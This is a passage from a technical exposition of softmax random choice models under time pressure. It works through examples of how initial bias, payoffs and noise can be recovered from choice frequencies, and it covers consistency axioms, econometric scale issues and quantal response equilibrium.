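
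Psychologists who model response times make a similar correction. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* separates the time a person spends accumulating evidence from the non-decision time spent seeing the options and moving to respond.

Mathematical models of fast choice support the idea that the bias dominates when time is very short. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) analyses a person who accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. An initial bias is a head start towards one threshold. As the deadline tightens, the probability that the person decides in line with this bias tends to one, whatever the evidence favours and however weak the bias. This is more extreme than softmax, in which the chooser in the example takes c only 75% of the time at t = 0. The two models would agree if the chooser's initial bias varied,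 favouring c on three occasions in four.

*Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) suggests that a group's quickest voluntary answers would be a poor substitute for answers forced by a deadline at t = 0. In its model of many independent deciders, the first to answer in a large population are those with the most extreme initial bias, and they follow it regardless of the evidence. Their answers would therefore overstate the typical person's bias.

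Suppose the experimenter's fastest condition lets in a little evidence, so that noise there is 10 instead of infinite. In the running example, the measured weights at λ = 2 are then 0.8 for a against c and 0.4 for b against c, instead of the true 1 and 0.5. Every weight shrinks by the same proportion, because each is the payoff gap multiplied by 1/2 − 1/10 instead of 1/2. Their order and ratios don't change, so u is still a psychometric utility for the relations that the experimenter measures. But the experimenter would wrongly find that the chooser has a slight initial bias towards a over b.

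An experimenter could also withhold information instead of limiting time, for example by hiding the terminal from the trader. This avoids the problem of latency, but what counts as bias then depends on which information the experimenter withholds. A shopper who sees only the front of the package has a different baseline from one who sees only the brand name.

### Log-odds and other measures of evidence

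In the example, the weight of evidence is 0.5 both for a over b and for b over c, so the two preferences are equally strong. But a's share against b rises by 12.2 percentage points, and b's share against c by only 10.5. An analyst who used percentage points would conclude that the person prefers a to b more strongly than b to c.

The order of preference does not depend on the scale used to measure change, because any sensible measure is positive when a's share rises. For an unbiased chooser, the ranking of pairs by strength of preference doesn't depend on the scale either, because all pairs start from 50% and the one with the higher final share has changed more on any scale. With bias, pairs start from different shares, so comparing the changes requires choosing a scale.

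The best argument for using log-odds to measure preference is that they add up, as utility differences do, when a person satisfies Luce's axioms. The log-odds of choosing a over c equal the log-odds of choosing a over b plus the log-odds of choosing b over c, here 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This argument doesn't apply to a person who violates the axioms.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also outline a weaker model that does not rely on log-odds. It requires only that p_t(a,b) be no greater than p_t(c,d) whenever the payoff gap and the bias gap between a and b are both no greater than those between c and d. The choice probability can be any function that rises with both gaps, and this function may differ from one deadline to the next. If a has a larger payoff gap over b than c has over d, but a smaller bias gap, the model does not determine which probability is larger. The researchers do not know which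 patterns of choice would guarantee that such a u and α exist, and they leave this for future research.

### When the bias already reflects value

Even when the chooser has no bias, Baccelli and Mongin's objections apply to equating strength of evidence with strength of preference. Bias adds another difficulty, because the things a person notices at a glance may be things they care about.

Suppose a shopper choosing between two yoghurts that differ only in price takes the cheaper one 90% of the time, whether she has no time or more time, because the label gives her no further information. The weight of evidence is zero, so by the definitions above she is indifferent between the yoghurts, and the 90% comes from her initial bias. But a shopper who likes to pay less, and sees at once which yoghurt costs less, could choose with the same frequencies. The first shopper's α is a habit or a reflex,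 while the second's is a taste, and no choice between these two yoghurts, at any deadline, distinguishes the two shoppers.

Experiments suggest that initial leanings often reflect value. Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, asked people to choose between items from different categories, such as jazz and rock. People chose items from their preferred category more often and more quickly, so these items served as defaults. *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* describes the design, in which 24 participants first rated how much they liked 432 foods, pieces of music and magazines. They then chose between pairs of items in blocks of nine, and the experimenters announced the two categories before each block. The experimenters measured a participant's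 prior preference as the difference between their average ratings of the two categories. A person who likes jazz more on average starts with a bias towards the jazz piece in every pair, even when they prefer the rock piece.

A bias of this kind need not spoil the measurement of u. Suppose the bias partly reflects the payoff, so that α(a) = κu(a) + γ(a), with κ positive and γ unrelated to value. The κu term is present both at t = 0 and after deliberation, so it cancels along with γ, and the weight of evidence is still (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t). The analyst's only mistake would be to call α a distortion, since part of it raises the probability of choosing the better option.

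The measurement goes wrong if the person doesn't deliberate about the attributes they noticed immediately. A shopper might see the price right away and then consider only the label. The weight of evidence, and the u that an analyst recovers from it, would reflect only the label. That u could rank an expensive yoghurt with a slightly better label above a much cheaper one that the shopper would rather buy.

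Choices made under long deadlines can test the softmax formula. As noise vanishes, the formula allows an option's share in a pair to approach only zero, 100% or, if the payoffs are equal, its share at t = 0. If the payoff from the label alone favours the expensive yoghurt, a shopper with unlimited time should always buy it, and a shopper who keeps buying the cheap one does not fit the formula.

In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had people repeatedly choose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and another participant. Pro-social people became more generous under time pressure and less generous when they had to wait, while selfish people did the opposite. Chen and Krajbich attribute this to a bias in the starting point of evidence accumulation, comparable to a prior belief.

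Suppose a pro-social person picks the generous division 80% of the time at t = 0 and 70% after some thought. The weight of evidence favors keeping the money, so the analyst concludes that the person prefers to keep it, although they still usually give it away. Softmax predicts that generosity will keep falling as noise goes to zero. If it levels off at 70% instead, softmax is wrong for this person, because 70% is not one of the three values it permits in that limit. The study's two-way pattern doesn't show which would happen, and the person's initial leaning towards generosity looks more like part of their character than a mistake to subtract.

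### Does the bias stay the same?

In their account of how softmax could arise from evidence accumulation, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require the initial bias to be the same under all deadlines. They argue that people have their prior information before they start thinking, so it can't depend on how long they will have to think. If the bias does vary with the deadline, they say, it captures something other than memory. They cite a 2010 experiment on snack choices by Milosavljevic and colleagues, whose data do not reject an initial bias of zero. This is only a weak test of the requirement, because a bias of zero is automatically the same under every deadline.

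Where researchers do find a bias, it can be hard to distinguish from the effects of other parts of the model. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to road users, such as people deciding whether to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. Allowing a biased starting point improved the fit in some of these publications. In one study, the bias favoured crossing when the vehicle started farther away, which a person can see at a glance. But the review warns that a better fit does not by itself show a prior tendency to respond one way. Estimates of the starting point, the rate of evidence, the threshold and the non-decision time can compensate for one another. An analyst who estimates α only from slower choices faces a similar problem.

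A prior preference can also affect the evidence. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* models two ways a person's prior preference could affect a choice: through the starting point, and through the beliefs that set the rate at which evidence accumulates. Only the effect on the starting point behaves like α. If a prior preference also adds an amount δ(a) to the rate for option a, the weight of evidence becomes (u(a) + δ(a) − u(b) − δ(b))/λ(t). The effect of the preference then grows with the evidence, so comparing choices with those at t = 0 does not remove it, and the analyst mistakes u + δ for the payoff.

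Habit raises a different problem because it can grow during the experiment. Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, distinguish defaults that come from how an experimenter displays the options from defaults that come from the chooser's internal state, and look for the second kind in repeated economic choices. Estimating p_t(a,b) requires many repetitions of the same choice, and if each repetition strengthens a habit, the bias changes during the measurement. An experimenter can mix short and long deadlines at random, instead of running all the short ones first, so that a growing habit affects both about equally.

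Finally, a deadline may change what people attend to, and with it the payoff their choices reflect. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes Lindner and Rose's study of choices between earlier and later payments. Under time pressure, people's long-run discounting and the curvature of their utility were quite stable, but they gave less extra weight to immediate payments. Lindner and Rose attribute this to attention, because people under pressure focused more on the size of payments than on their timing. A single u for all deadlines can't represent such a person unless the change takes the form of a fixed bias.

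*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* also attributes the effect of time pressure to attention. In its first study, people under high pressure took 0.86 seconds on average and chose generously 36.5% of the time, compared with 3.71 seconds and 41.1% under low pressure. This drop in average generosity did not appear in either of two replications. But stable averages would not show that each person's payoff is stable, because some people may become more generous under pressure while others become less so, as Chen and Krajbich found.

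### Two deadlines and no time zero

If an experimenter never observes choices at t = 0, two positive deadlines still reveal something. Let s be the shorter deadline and t the longer one. Subtracting the log-odds at s from those at t gives

ℓ_t(a,b) − ℓ_s(a,b) = (u(a) − u(b)) × (1/λ(t) − 1/λ(s)).

The bias cancels again if it is the same at both deadlines. The last factor is the same for every pair. If noise is lower at t than at s, this factor is positive, and the changes in log-odds give all the payoff gaps up to a common unit.

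In the running example, noise is 2 at s and 1 at t. From s to t, the log-odds for a against c rise by 1, from −0.10 to 0.90, and those for b against c rise by 0.5, from −0.60 to −0.10. So a is twice as far above c as b is, which matches the payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c.

The experimenter has to know from a source other than the choice frequencies that noise falls. If noise rose instead, the factor would be negative and the same calculation would reverse the ranking. Any set of choices that fits payoffs u with falling noise also fits payoffs −u with rising noise and a suitably adjusted bias.

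The bias is harder to recover. Set the payoff of c to 0, that of a to 1 and that of b to 0.5, and write x for the unknown value of 1/λ(s) in these units. At the shorter deadline, the log-odds for a against c are x plus the difference in bias, so

α(a) − α(c) = −0.10 − x, and α(b) − α(c) = −0.60 − 0.5x.

Every positive x fits the choices at both deadlines exactly. Different values imply very different choices at t = 0:

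| x | a chosen over c at t = 0 | b chosen over c at t = 0 | a chosen over b at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 (true value) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% | 27% |

The data therefore determine α only up to an added multiple of u. A third or fourth positive deadline doesn't help, because adding the same constant to 1/λ at every such deadline and subtracting that constant times u from α leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' proof that the bias is unique up to an added constant uses the choices at t = 0.

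One pair of options with no initial bias between them is enough to supply the missing information, provided that their payoffs differ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a variant of the QR code experiment in which subjects see a single code and choose to earn a dollar either for each black square or for each white one. The experimenter tells them that black and white majorities are equally likely, which should leave them with no reason to favour either. If an experimenter similarly knows that the chooser in the running example has no bias between a and b, then −0.10 − x must equal −0.60 − 0.5x. This gives x = 1 and a bias towards c of 1.10, which is ln 3.

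## The noise parameter and what choice data can recover

The weight of evidence removes the bias from the log-odds, leaving a payoff gap divided by the noise λ(t). This ratio alone does not determine the payoffs and the noise separately.

### How noise sets the error rate

Suppose a has a higher payoff than b, so that choosing b is the error. At deliberation time t the chooser makes this error with probability

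p_t(b,a) = 1 / (1 + exp((u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b))).

For a chooser without bias, the error rate depends only on the ratio of the noise to the payoff gap. It is 38% when the noise is twice the gap, 27% when they are equal, 12% when the noise is half the gap and 2% when it is a quarter.

Initial bias multiplies the odds of an error by a constant, which is 3 for the choice between a and c in the running example. An unbiased chooser's error rate falls to 5% when the noise is about a third of the payoff gap, but with this bias the noise has to fall to a quarter of the gap.

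### Why one set of choices cannot separate payoff from noise

Multiplying the payoffs u and the noise λ by the same number leaves every choice frequency unchanged, so we can recover only the ratio u/λ from an unbiased chooser's choices at a single deadline.

Analysts with one data set usually set λ to 1 and so measure payoffs in units of noise. This causes problems only when they compare the result with an estimate from other conditions, where the unit may be different.

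If the chooser may also have initial biases, we can infer even less from a single random choice rule. At λ = 1, the Luce values in the running example are 2, 1 and 1.10. A chooser who gains nothing from any of the options but has initial biases of 2, 1 and 1.10 would choose each option with the same probability as the chooser in the example.

Choices at several deadlines let us recover the ratio between noise levels, because the softmax formula keeps u the same at all of them. If the log-odds for a over b are 0.5 at one deadline and 1 at a longer one, and there is no bias between the two options, the noise at the longer deadline is half as large. The unit of payoff is still arbitrary.

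Attributing the change to noise assumes that tastes stay the same. Doubling the payoffs at constant noise would produce the same frequencies as halving the noise. Choices can contradict the assumption only when the payoff gaps change in different proportions. If the log odds of choosing a over b double from one deadline to the next while the log odds of choosing b over c stay at the same nonzero value, no change in noise can account for both.

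### The recovery formulas

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give explicit formulas for all three quantities. The analyst picks two reference options, r and z, such that deliberation raises r's share against z above its share at t = 0. Then, for any option x,

û(x) = w_s(x,z)/w_s(r,z), α̂(x) = ℓ_0(x,z), λ̂(t) = 1/w_t(r,z),

where s is any one deadline after zero, and the hats mark recovered values. For x = z, the weight of evidence and the log-odds are zero.

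The formulas work because w_s(x,z) equals (u(x) − u(z))/λ(s). Dividing by w_s(r,z) cancels λ(s) and leaves the ratio of the payoff gap between x and z to the gap between r and z. This gives r a payoff of 1 and z a payoff of 0. The recovered noise is λ(t)/(u(r) − u(z)), which is the true noise in units of the gap between r and z. For a chooser without bias, log-odds can replace weights of evidence throughout, and the analyst doesn't need choices at t = 0.

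In the running example, let a be r and c be z. The choice shares then yield the following values.

| True noise | a chosen over c | b chosen over c | w_t(a,c) | w_t(b,c) | û(b) | λ̂(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | | | | |
| 2 | 47.5% | 35.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 71.1% | 47.5% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 71.1% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The recovered payoffs of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the recovered biases are −1.10, −1.10 and 0. The recovered noise is half its true value at every deadline because the true payoff gap between a and c is 2, twice the recovered gap.

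If a and b were the reference pair, the payoffs would be 1, 0 and −1, and the noise levels 2, 1 and 0.5. These noise levels match the true ones only because the true gap between a and b is 1. The two sets of answers describe the same chooser, because doubling the earlier payoffs and noise levels and then subtracting 1 from the payoffs gives the later set.

The payoff is therefore cardinally unique, the bias is unique up to an added constant, and the noise is unique once the analyst has fixed the unit of payoff. This chooser's noise is four times as high at the shortest deadline as at the longest whatever the unit, but its value of 2 at the shortest deadline depends on the unit chosen.

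For some choosers, choice data cannot identify the noise parameter λ. If the choice frequencies are the same at every deadline, including t = 0, every weight of evidence is zero and no pair can serve as a reference. The payoff must then be the same for all options, the bias equals the observed log-odds, and any λ fits. One example is the shopper who takes the cheaper yoghurt 90% of the time at every deadline.

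The table's three calculations of û(b) all give 0.5. The axioms behind the formulas imply this agreement, and an analyst can test for it. In real data, sampling error makes the answers differ a little even when the model is right. Analysts therefore usually estimate all the quantities together by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

### When noise falls with time

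Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, unless choice frequencies are the same at all deadlines, noise never rises as the deadline lengthens if and only if the error rate never rises. The error rate never rises if and only if, for any menu and any payoff cutoff, the probability of choosing an option with a payoff above the cutoff never falls as the deadline lengthens.

For an option x above the cutoff and an option y below it, the odds of choosing x over y are exp((u(x) − u(y))/λ) times a constant that comes from the bias. Since the payoff gap is positive, these odds rise as λ falls. This holds for every such pair, so the combined share of the options above the cutoff rises. In the running example, the chance of getting a or b from the full menu rises from 40% at t = 0 to 59%, 77% and 95%, even though b's own share rises and then falls.

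Whether noise falls as people take more time to choose is an empirical question. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite experiments on quick choices among foods, by Milosavljevic and colleagues in 2010 and Reutskaja and colleagues in 2011, which suggest that people choose worse under greater time pressure. The experimenters judged the choices against preferences they had elicited earlier, rather than inferring errors from choice frequencies. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also mention evidence that slack deadlines leave room for procrastination, distraction and fatigue. Noise might then fall over the first minutes and rise over the following days. The softmax formula could still describe such choices, but extra time would no longer help the person discover what they prefer.

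Even if noise never rises, it may level off. Suppose it falls to 0.5 and stays there. However long the chooser has, they then take a over c only 94.8% of the time. To exclude this, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add the condition that, without time pressure, an option's share in a pair is 0, 100% or the same as at t = 0. Together with error rates that never rise, the condition forces noise to zero. In the limit the probability of choosing a from menu A is

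p_∞(a,A) = exp α(a) / Σ_b exp α(b),

where the sum runs over the options with the highest payoff in A, and a is one of them. All other options have probability zero.

Choices in this limit reveal only the order of the payoffs, and the recovery formulas break down because the weights of evidence are infinite.

### Combining data sets with different noise

Econometricians met the same problem when they began to combine data from different sources. Their index t can stand for a city instead of a deadline, or distinguish what people say they would buy from what they actually buy. They call 1/λ the scale of the model, and they call a logit heteroscedastic if its noise differs between data sets. Around 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa used this approach to combine travellers' stated intentions with their actual choices. An analyst assumes the same payoffs in both data sets, sets the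 noise in one to 1, and estimates the noise in the other relative to it.

Suppose a yoghurt's payoff falls by 2 for each euro of its price and rises by 1 if it is organic. If noise is 1 in supermarket data and 0.5 in a survey, separate logit models give these coefficients:

| | Price, per euro | Organic | Value of organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | −2 | 1 | €0.50 |
| Survey | −4 | 2 | €0.50 |

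The price coefficient is twice as large in the survey data only because the noise differs, since each coefficient estimates payoff divided by noise. It doesn't show that people care twice as much about price when they answer a survey. The ratio of the organic coefficient to the price coefficient doesn't depend on the noise. It gives the price increase that exactly offsets the benefit of being organic, which is 50 cents in both data sets.

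Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for comparing payoff coefficients between data sets. The analyst first fits a separate model to each data set, then fits a joint model in which the data sets share the same payoff coefficients but can have different noise levels. If the joint model fits much worse, tastes differ between the data sets. If it fits about as well, the analyst then tests whether the noise levels are equal.

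Comparing groups of people requires the same care. If older shoppers have a price coefficient of −4 and younger ones −2, the older group may be more sensitive to price or may choose more consistently. A firm that lowered its prices for older shoppers on this evidence could be responding to a difference in noise. Comparing ratios of coefficients detects some differences in taste but cannot fully identify them. Suppose both groups have a coefficient of 1 for organic, so that organic is worth 50 cents to younger shoppers and 25 cents to older ones, and the younger group's noise is 1. If the older group's noise is also 1, they care twice as much about price as the younger group and equally about organic. If it is 0.5, they care equally about price and half as much about organic.

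The ambiguity also affects models in which each consumer has their own tastes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the argument that much of the apparent variety in tastes is a difference in scale. On this view, some consumers choose more randomly than others, which makes all their coefficients smaller. The paper develops a model that allows for both kinds of variety and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Stephane Hess and John Rose warned in 2012 that even such a model may attribute variation in taste to noise.

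### How accurate the estimates are

The recovery formulas are exact when the choice probabilities are known exactly, but an experimenter has to estimate them from a finite number of choices. The standard error of log-odds estimated from n choices is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. For a given n, it is smallest when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

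Suppose the experimenter observes the chooser in the running example 100 times between a and c at t = 0 and 100 times at each later deadline. The standard error of λ̂ is 31% of its value when the true noise is 2, 16% when it is 1, and 13% when it is 0.5. When noise is high, the weight of evidence is small relative to the sampling error. When noise is very low, the chooser makes too few errors to count. With noise of 0.25, for example, the chooser takes c about once in a thousand choices, so about 90% of such experiments would record no choice of c, and the analyst could not compute the log-odds.

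Estimation is harder when the payoff depends on an unknown parameter. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, studied a common model of choices between lotteries. In this model, the utility of an amount of money is the amount raised to an exponent, which is below 1 for a person who avoids risk and above 1 for one who seeks it. A second parameter, choice consistency, is the inverse of noise. Because the exponent also changes the utility differences between lotteries, an error in one parameter can largely offset an error in the other.

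One of their examples has two choices:

- A pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, while B pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56.
- C pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, while D pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45.

A risk-averse person with an exponent of 0.8 and noise of 8.3 takes B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time. A risk-seeking person with an exponent of 1.2 and noise of 53 takes them at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point. We could not tell these two people apart by having them repeat the two choices any realistic number of times.

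To measure how much this matters, Olschewski and colleagues simulated a person making 60 choices, estimated both parameters from those choices, and repeated this 10,000 times. They compared three sets of lottery pairs. The first was random. The second, from earlier research, left out pairs in which one lottery is better whatever the person's attitude to risk, and pairs with very unequal expected values. They built the third from pairs in which the better lottery changes as the exponent rises from 0.2 to 2.8, so every choice gives information about risk attitude.

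| Lottery pairs | Average error in exponent | Average error in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 447% |
| No dominated lotteries | 21% | 168% |
| Ranking depends on risk attitude | 12% | 76% |

The consistency estimates were scattered and too high on average, by about 40% even with the best set, so an analyst would tend to underestimate noise. With the random set, the two estimates had a correlation of about −0.7, and around 35% of the simulations misclassified a risk-averse person as risk-neutral or risk-seeking, or vice versa.

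Rescaling the utilities, for instance by dividing each gap by a measure of how much the lotteries' utilities vary, removed most of the correlation and made the estimates of consistency far more accurate, but it did not improve the estimates of the exponent. With 180 choices from the best set, rescaling reduced the average error in consistency from about 40% to 14%, and reducing it to 5% took about 900 choices. Sixty different choices were at least as informative as 15 choices repeated four times, even for estimating consistency. These results are for an ideal case, because the simulated people followed exactly the model that Olschewski and colleagues fitted to them.

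### Noise and experience in games

The index t can also count how often a person has faced the same problem. The economist Charles Plott suggested in 1996 that people learn through reflection and practice how well the available options serve their needs, and end up choosing optimally. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that softmax can describe learning through practice as well as reflection, with noise falling as experience grows.

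In a game, a player's payoff from each strategy also depends on what the others do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, suppose that players choose strategies according to their relative expected payoffs, with some error, and expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, players correctly expect one another's choice probabilities. With logit errors, each player's choices follow the multinomial logit, with u as the expected payoff. As noise goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

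Game theorists usually write λ for the inverse of noise and call it precision. In most applications, they resolve the ambiguity between payoff and noise by assuming that the payoff is money, so both are measured in cents.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that the general theory can fit any behaviour in any single game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, show how this can happen when errors differ between strategies. Suppose one strategy pays 1 and another pays 2, and the player overvalues the worse strategy by 2 in nine cases out of ten and undervalues it by 18 in the tenth. The average error is zero, yet the player chooses the worse strategy 90% of the time. An unrestricted initial bias gives softmax similar freedom at a single deadline. Goeree and colleagues reply that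 applications assume independent errors with the same distribution for every strategy. Under that assumption, a player must choose the better-paying of two strategies at least half the time. Using the same model for several versions of a game restricts it further, much as observing several deadlines restricts softmax.

Jack Ochs ran one of the experiments that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed. A row player and a column player each chose between two options. The row player earned 4 points if both chose their first option and 1 point if both chose their second. The column player earned 1 point if they chose differently. In the Nash equilibrium the row player takes the first option half the time and the column player 20% of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's estimation and reproduced their precision values. The estimates, converted to noise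 in 1982 cents, are as follows.

| Rounds | Row player takes first option | Column player takes first option | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | about 0 |

Noise rises slightly and then falls, which broadly fits learning, but the last estimate is doubtful. Turocy also tried a method that computes expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and then finds the noise that best explains the choices. It gives 0.30 as well for rounds 33 to 48, but infinite noise for rounds 49 to 52. In those last four rounds, the row player's first option earned 1.14 points on average and the second 0.72, yet row players chose the first less than half the time. Column players would have won 54.5% of the time with their first option but chose it only 28.5% of the time. Because players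 in both roles more often chose the option that paid less, random choice is the best fit this method can find. The original method looks for the equilibrium closest to the observed frequencies, which for these rounds is the Nash equilibrium.

Small samples alone can make estimates of noise vary widely. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each, from players whose true precision was 1.5. The estimates from McKelvey and Palfrey's method averaged 1.50, but half of them fell outside the range from 1.05 to 1.88, and the extremes were 0 and 5.17. Noise is the reciprocal of precision, so the true noise was 0.67 and the extreme estimates were infinity and 0.19.

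Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think the wider evidence from games suggests that noise falls as sophisticated players come to understand their situation better. In two of the studies they cite, Agranov and colleagues (2015) and Ortega and Stocker (2016), t is the time a player had to consider the options before choosing, as in the original softmax process, rather than the number of rounds played.

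## Which patterns of choice the model forbids

The recovery formulas return a payoff for every option, but a critic can object that these payoffs mean nothing, because researchers fit the softmax curve for convenience and u may be only a by-product of the fit. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) argue that in much research on decisions, researchers build detailed theories of utility and then attach an "off-the-shelf" curve with little discussion of why choices should follow it. The curve is usually the logit or the probit, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter call such additions convenience assumptions, because they make the statistics easier but have no basis in psychology.

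In one example, three shops sell the same computer with different promotions. Promotion x gives a 10% chance of 100 dollars, y gives a 50% chance of 40 dollars, and z gives 25 dollars for certain. A buyer's utility for a chance q of winning m dollars is q(m^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r), where r is positive for buyers who avoid risk and negative for buyers who seek it. The table shows the utility gaps for two buyers.

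| Buyer | z over x | y over x | z over y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, r = −0.4 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Risk-averse, r = 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gaps have the same order for both buyers. If we assume only that people choose an option more often the more strongly they prefer it, we cannot tell from the order of the choice frequencies which buyer avoids risk. The logit model also assumes that log-odds are proportional to the gaps, so the log-odds for y over x should be nine times those for z over y if the buyer seeks risk, and only slightly larger if the buyer avoids it. With enough data, the model gives a precise estimate of r, but the confidence interval does not account for uncertainty about the curve.

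### Why one deadline proves nothing

The objection holds for a softmax process with a single deadline after t = 0. If choices at t = 0 and at four seconds each satisfy Luce's axioms, the formula fits them exactly, because the analyst can set α to the Luce values at t = 0, u to the change in Luce values by four seconds, and λ to 1.

The formula fits perfectly even when the choices come from different people. If an analyst labels one shopper's choices t = 0 and another's t = 4, u is the difference between the two shoppers' Luce values. This u satisfies all three conditions for a psychometric utility, because preference, strength and ease are all defined by the same change in log-odds, but it describes nobody's preferences. With one deadline, calling u a utility is a convention that no choices could contradict.

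A second deadline changes this, because the formula requires the same u at both.

### Consistency between deadlines

For a chooser without initial bias, the requirement that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call Consistency is that if the person chooses a over b more often than c over d at one deadline, they must do so at every other deadline. An analyst can check this from raw frequencies, without assuming a logistic or any other curve, which answers part of Cavagnaro and Regenwetter's complaint.

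Choices that follow softmax can break this rule when there is an initial bias. The chooser in the running example chooses a over b more often than a over c at λ = 2, but less often at λ = 0.5. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore state three axioms for the general case in terms of the weight of evidence. In each, t is a deadline greater than zero and s is a longer deadline.

- **Intensity Consistency:** w_t(a,b) > w_t(c,d) if and only if w_s(a,b) > w_s(c,d). Preferences keep their order of strength.
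- **Preference Consistency:** if p_t(a,b) > p_0(a,b), then p_s(a,b) > p_0(a,b). If some deliberation raises a's share against b above its starting level, more deliberation leaves it above that level.
- **Ease Consistency:** if |w_t(a,b)| ≤ |w_t(c,d)|, then |w_s(a,b)| ≤ |w_s(c,d)|. A comparison that is no easier than another does not become easier than it with time.

Preference Consistency allows a's share to fall between t and s, as long as it stays above its value at t = 0. The noise in the softmax model can rise without breaking any of the three axioms.

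The next table shows the weights of evidence for four imaginary people choosing among three options.

| Person | a over b, short | b over c, short | a over b, long | b over c, long | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Preference, Intensity |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Ease, Intensity |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | none |

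Ada's choices fit softmax with noise that halves between the deadlines. Ben reverses every preference. Cleo always ranks the options a, b, c, but b is close to a at the short deadline and close to c at the long one, so no single payoff describes her choices. Dan satisfies all three axioms but does not fit the formula, because the ratio of his a-to-b gap to his b-to-c gap is a quarter at the short deadline and two thirds at the long one. Dividing a fixed payoff by a changing noise level cannot change this ratio.

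### The representation theorem

Dan escapes the axioms only because he has so few options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove their main theorem for a connected set of options, such as all the mixtures of apple and orange juice. Suppose the random choice rule at every deadline, including t = 0, satisfies Luce's axioms and choice frequencies vary continuously with the options. Then these three statements are equivalent:

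1. the choices satisfy Intensity Consistency;
2. the choices satisfy Preference Consistency and Ease Consistency;
3. the choices follow the softmax formula, with continuous u and α.

The axioms follow from the formula because the weight of evidence is a payoff gap divided by λ(t), and dividing every gap by the same positive number preserves their order.

The proof in the other direction begins with Luce's theorem, which gives a set of values v_t for each deadline. We can shift each set so that v_t(z) = 0 for the same arbitrary option z. Let α = v_0 and u_t = v_t − α. Then w_t(a,b) = u_t(a) − u_t(b), so differences in u_t represent the strength of preference at deadline t. The proof has not yet shown how the u_t for different deadlines are related.

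Intensity Consistency makes the strength ranking the same at every deadline, so differences in u_t and differences in u_s represent the same ranking. On a connected set such a representation is cardinally unique, so u_s = k u_t + h, with k positive. Both functions are zero at z, so h is zero and u_s = k u_t. If u is the function for one chosen deadline and 1/λ(t) is the multiple that turns u into u_t, then v_t = u/λ(t) + α, which is the softmax formula.

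Preference Consistency and Ease Consistency each forbid changes in one direction only, but applying them to mixtures can rule out changes in the other direction too. Suppose a drinker is indifferent between pure orange and pure apple juice at a short deadline and prefers orange at a longer one. Preference Consistency allows this, but Ease Consistency does not. At the longer deadline, some mixture m lies a third of the way from apple to orange in u_s, so choosing between m and orange is easier than choosing between m and apple. Ease Consistency then requires the same at the short deadline. But there the drinker values orange and apple equally, so m is equally far from both, and the two choices are equally easy.

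An experimenter with eight snacks has no mixtures to appeal to. For this case, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove another version in their 2021 working paper, which holds for any set of options and does not need continuity. It replaces the order of the weights with their ratios:

w_t(a,b)/w_t(c,d) = w_s(a,b)/w_s(c,d),

whenever either side is defined. Together with Luce's axioms and Preference Consistency, this condition holds exactly when the softmax formula does. It excludes Dan, whose ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.67. Ben passes it, since both his ratios are 1, but he would need negative noise at the long deadline, and Preference Consistency excludes that.

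Neither version requires the analyst to know what the options are worth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast this with Matejka and McKay's 2015 axioms, which assume that the analyst knows the facts that determine the chooser's utility. An experimenter who draws the QR codes knows how many black squares each one has, but a shop does not know the true value of a yoghurt to its customers.

### Counting the restrictions

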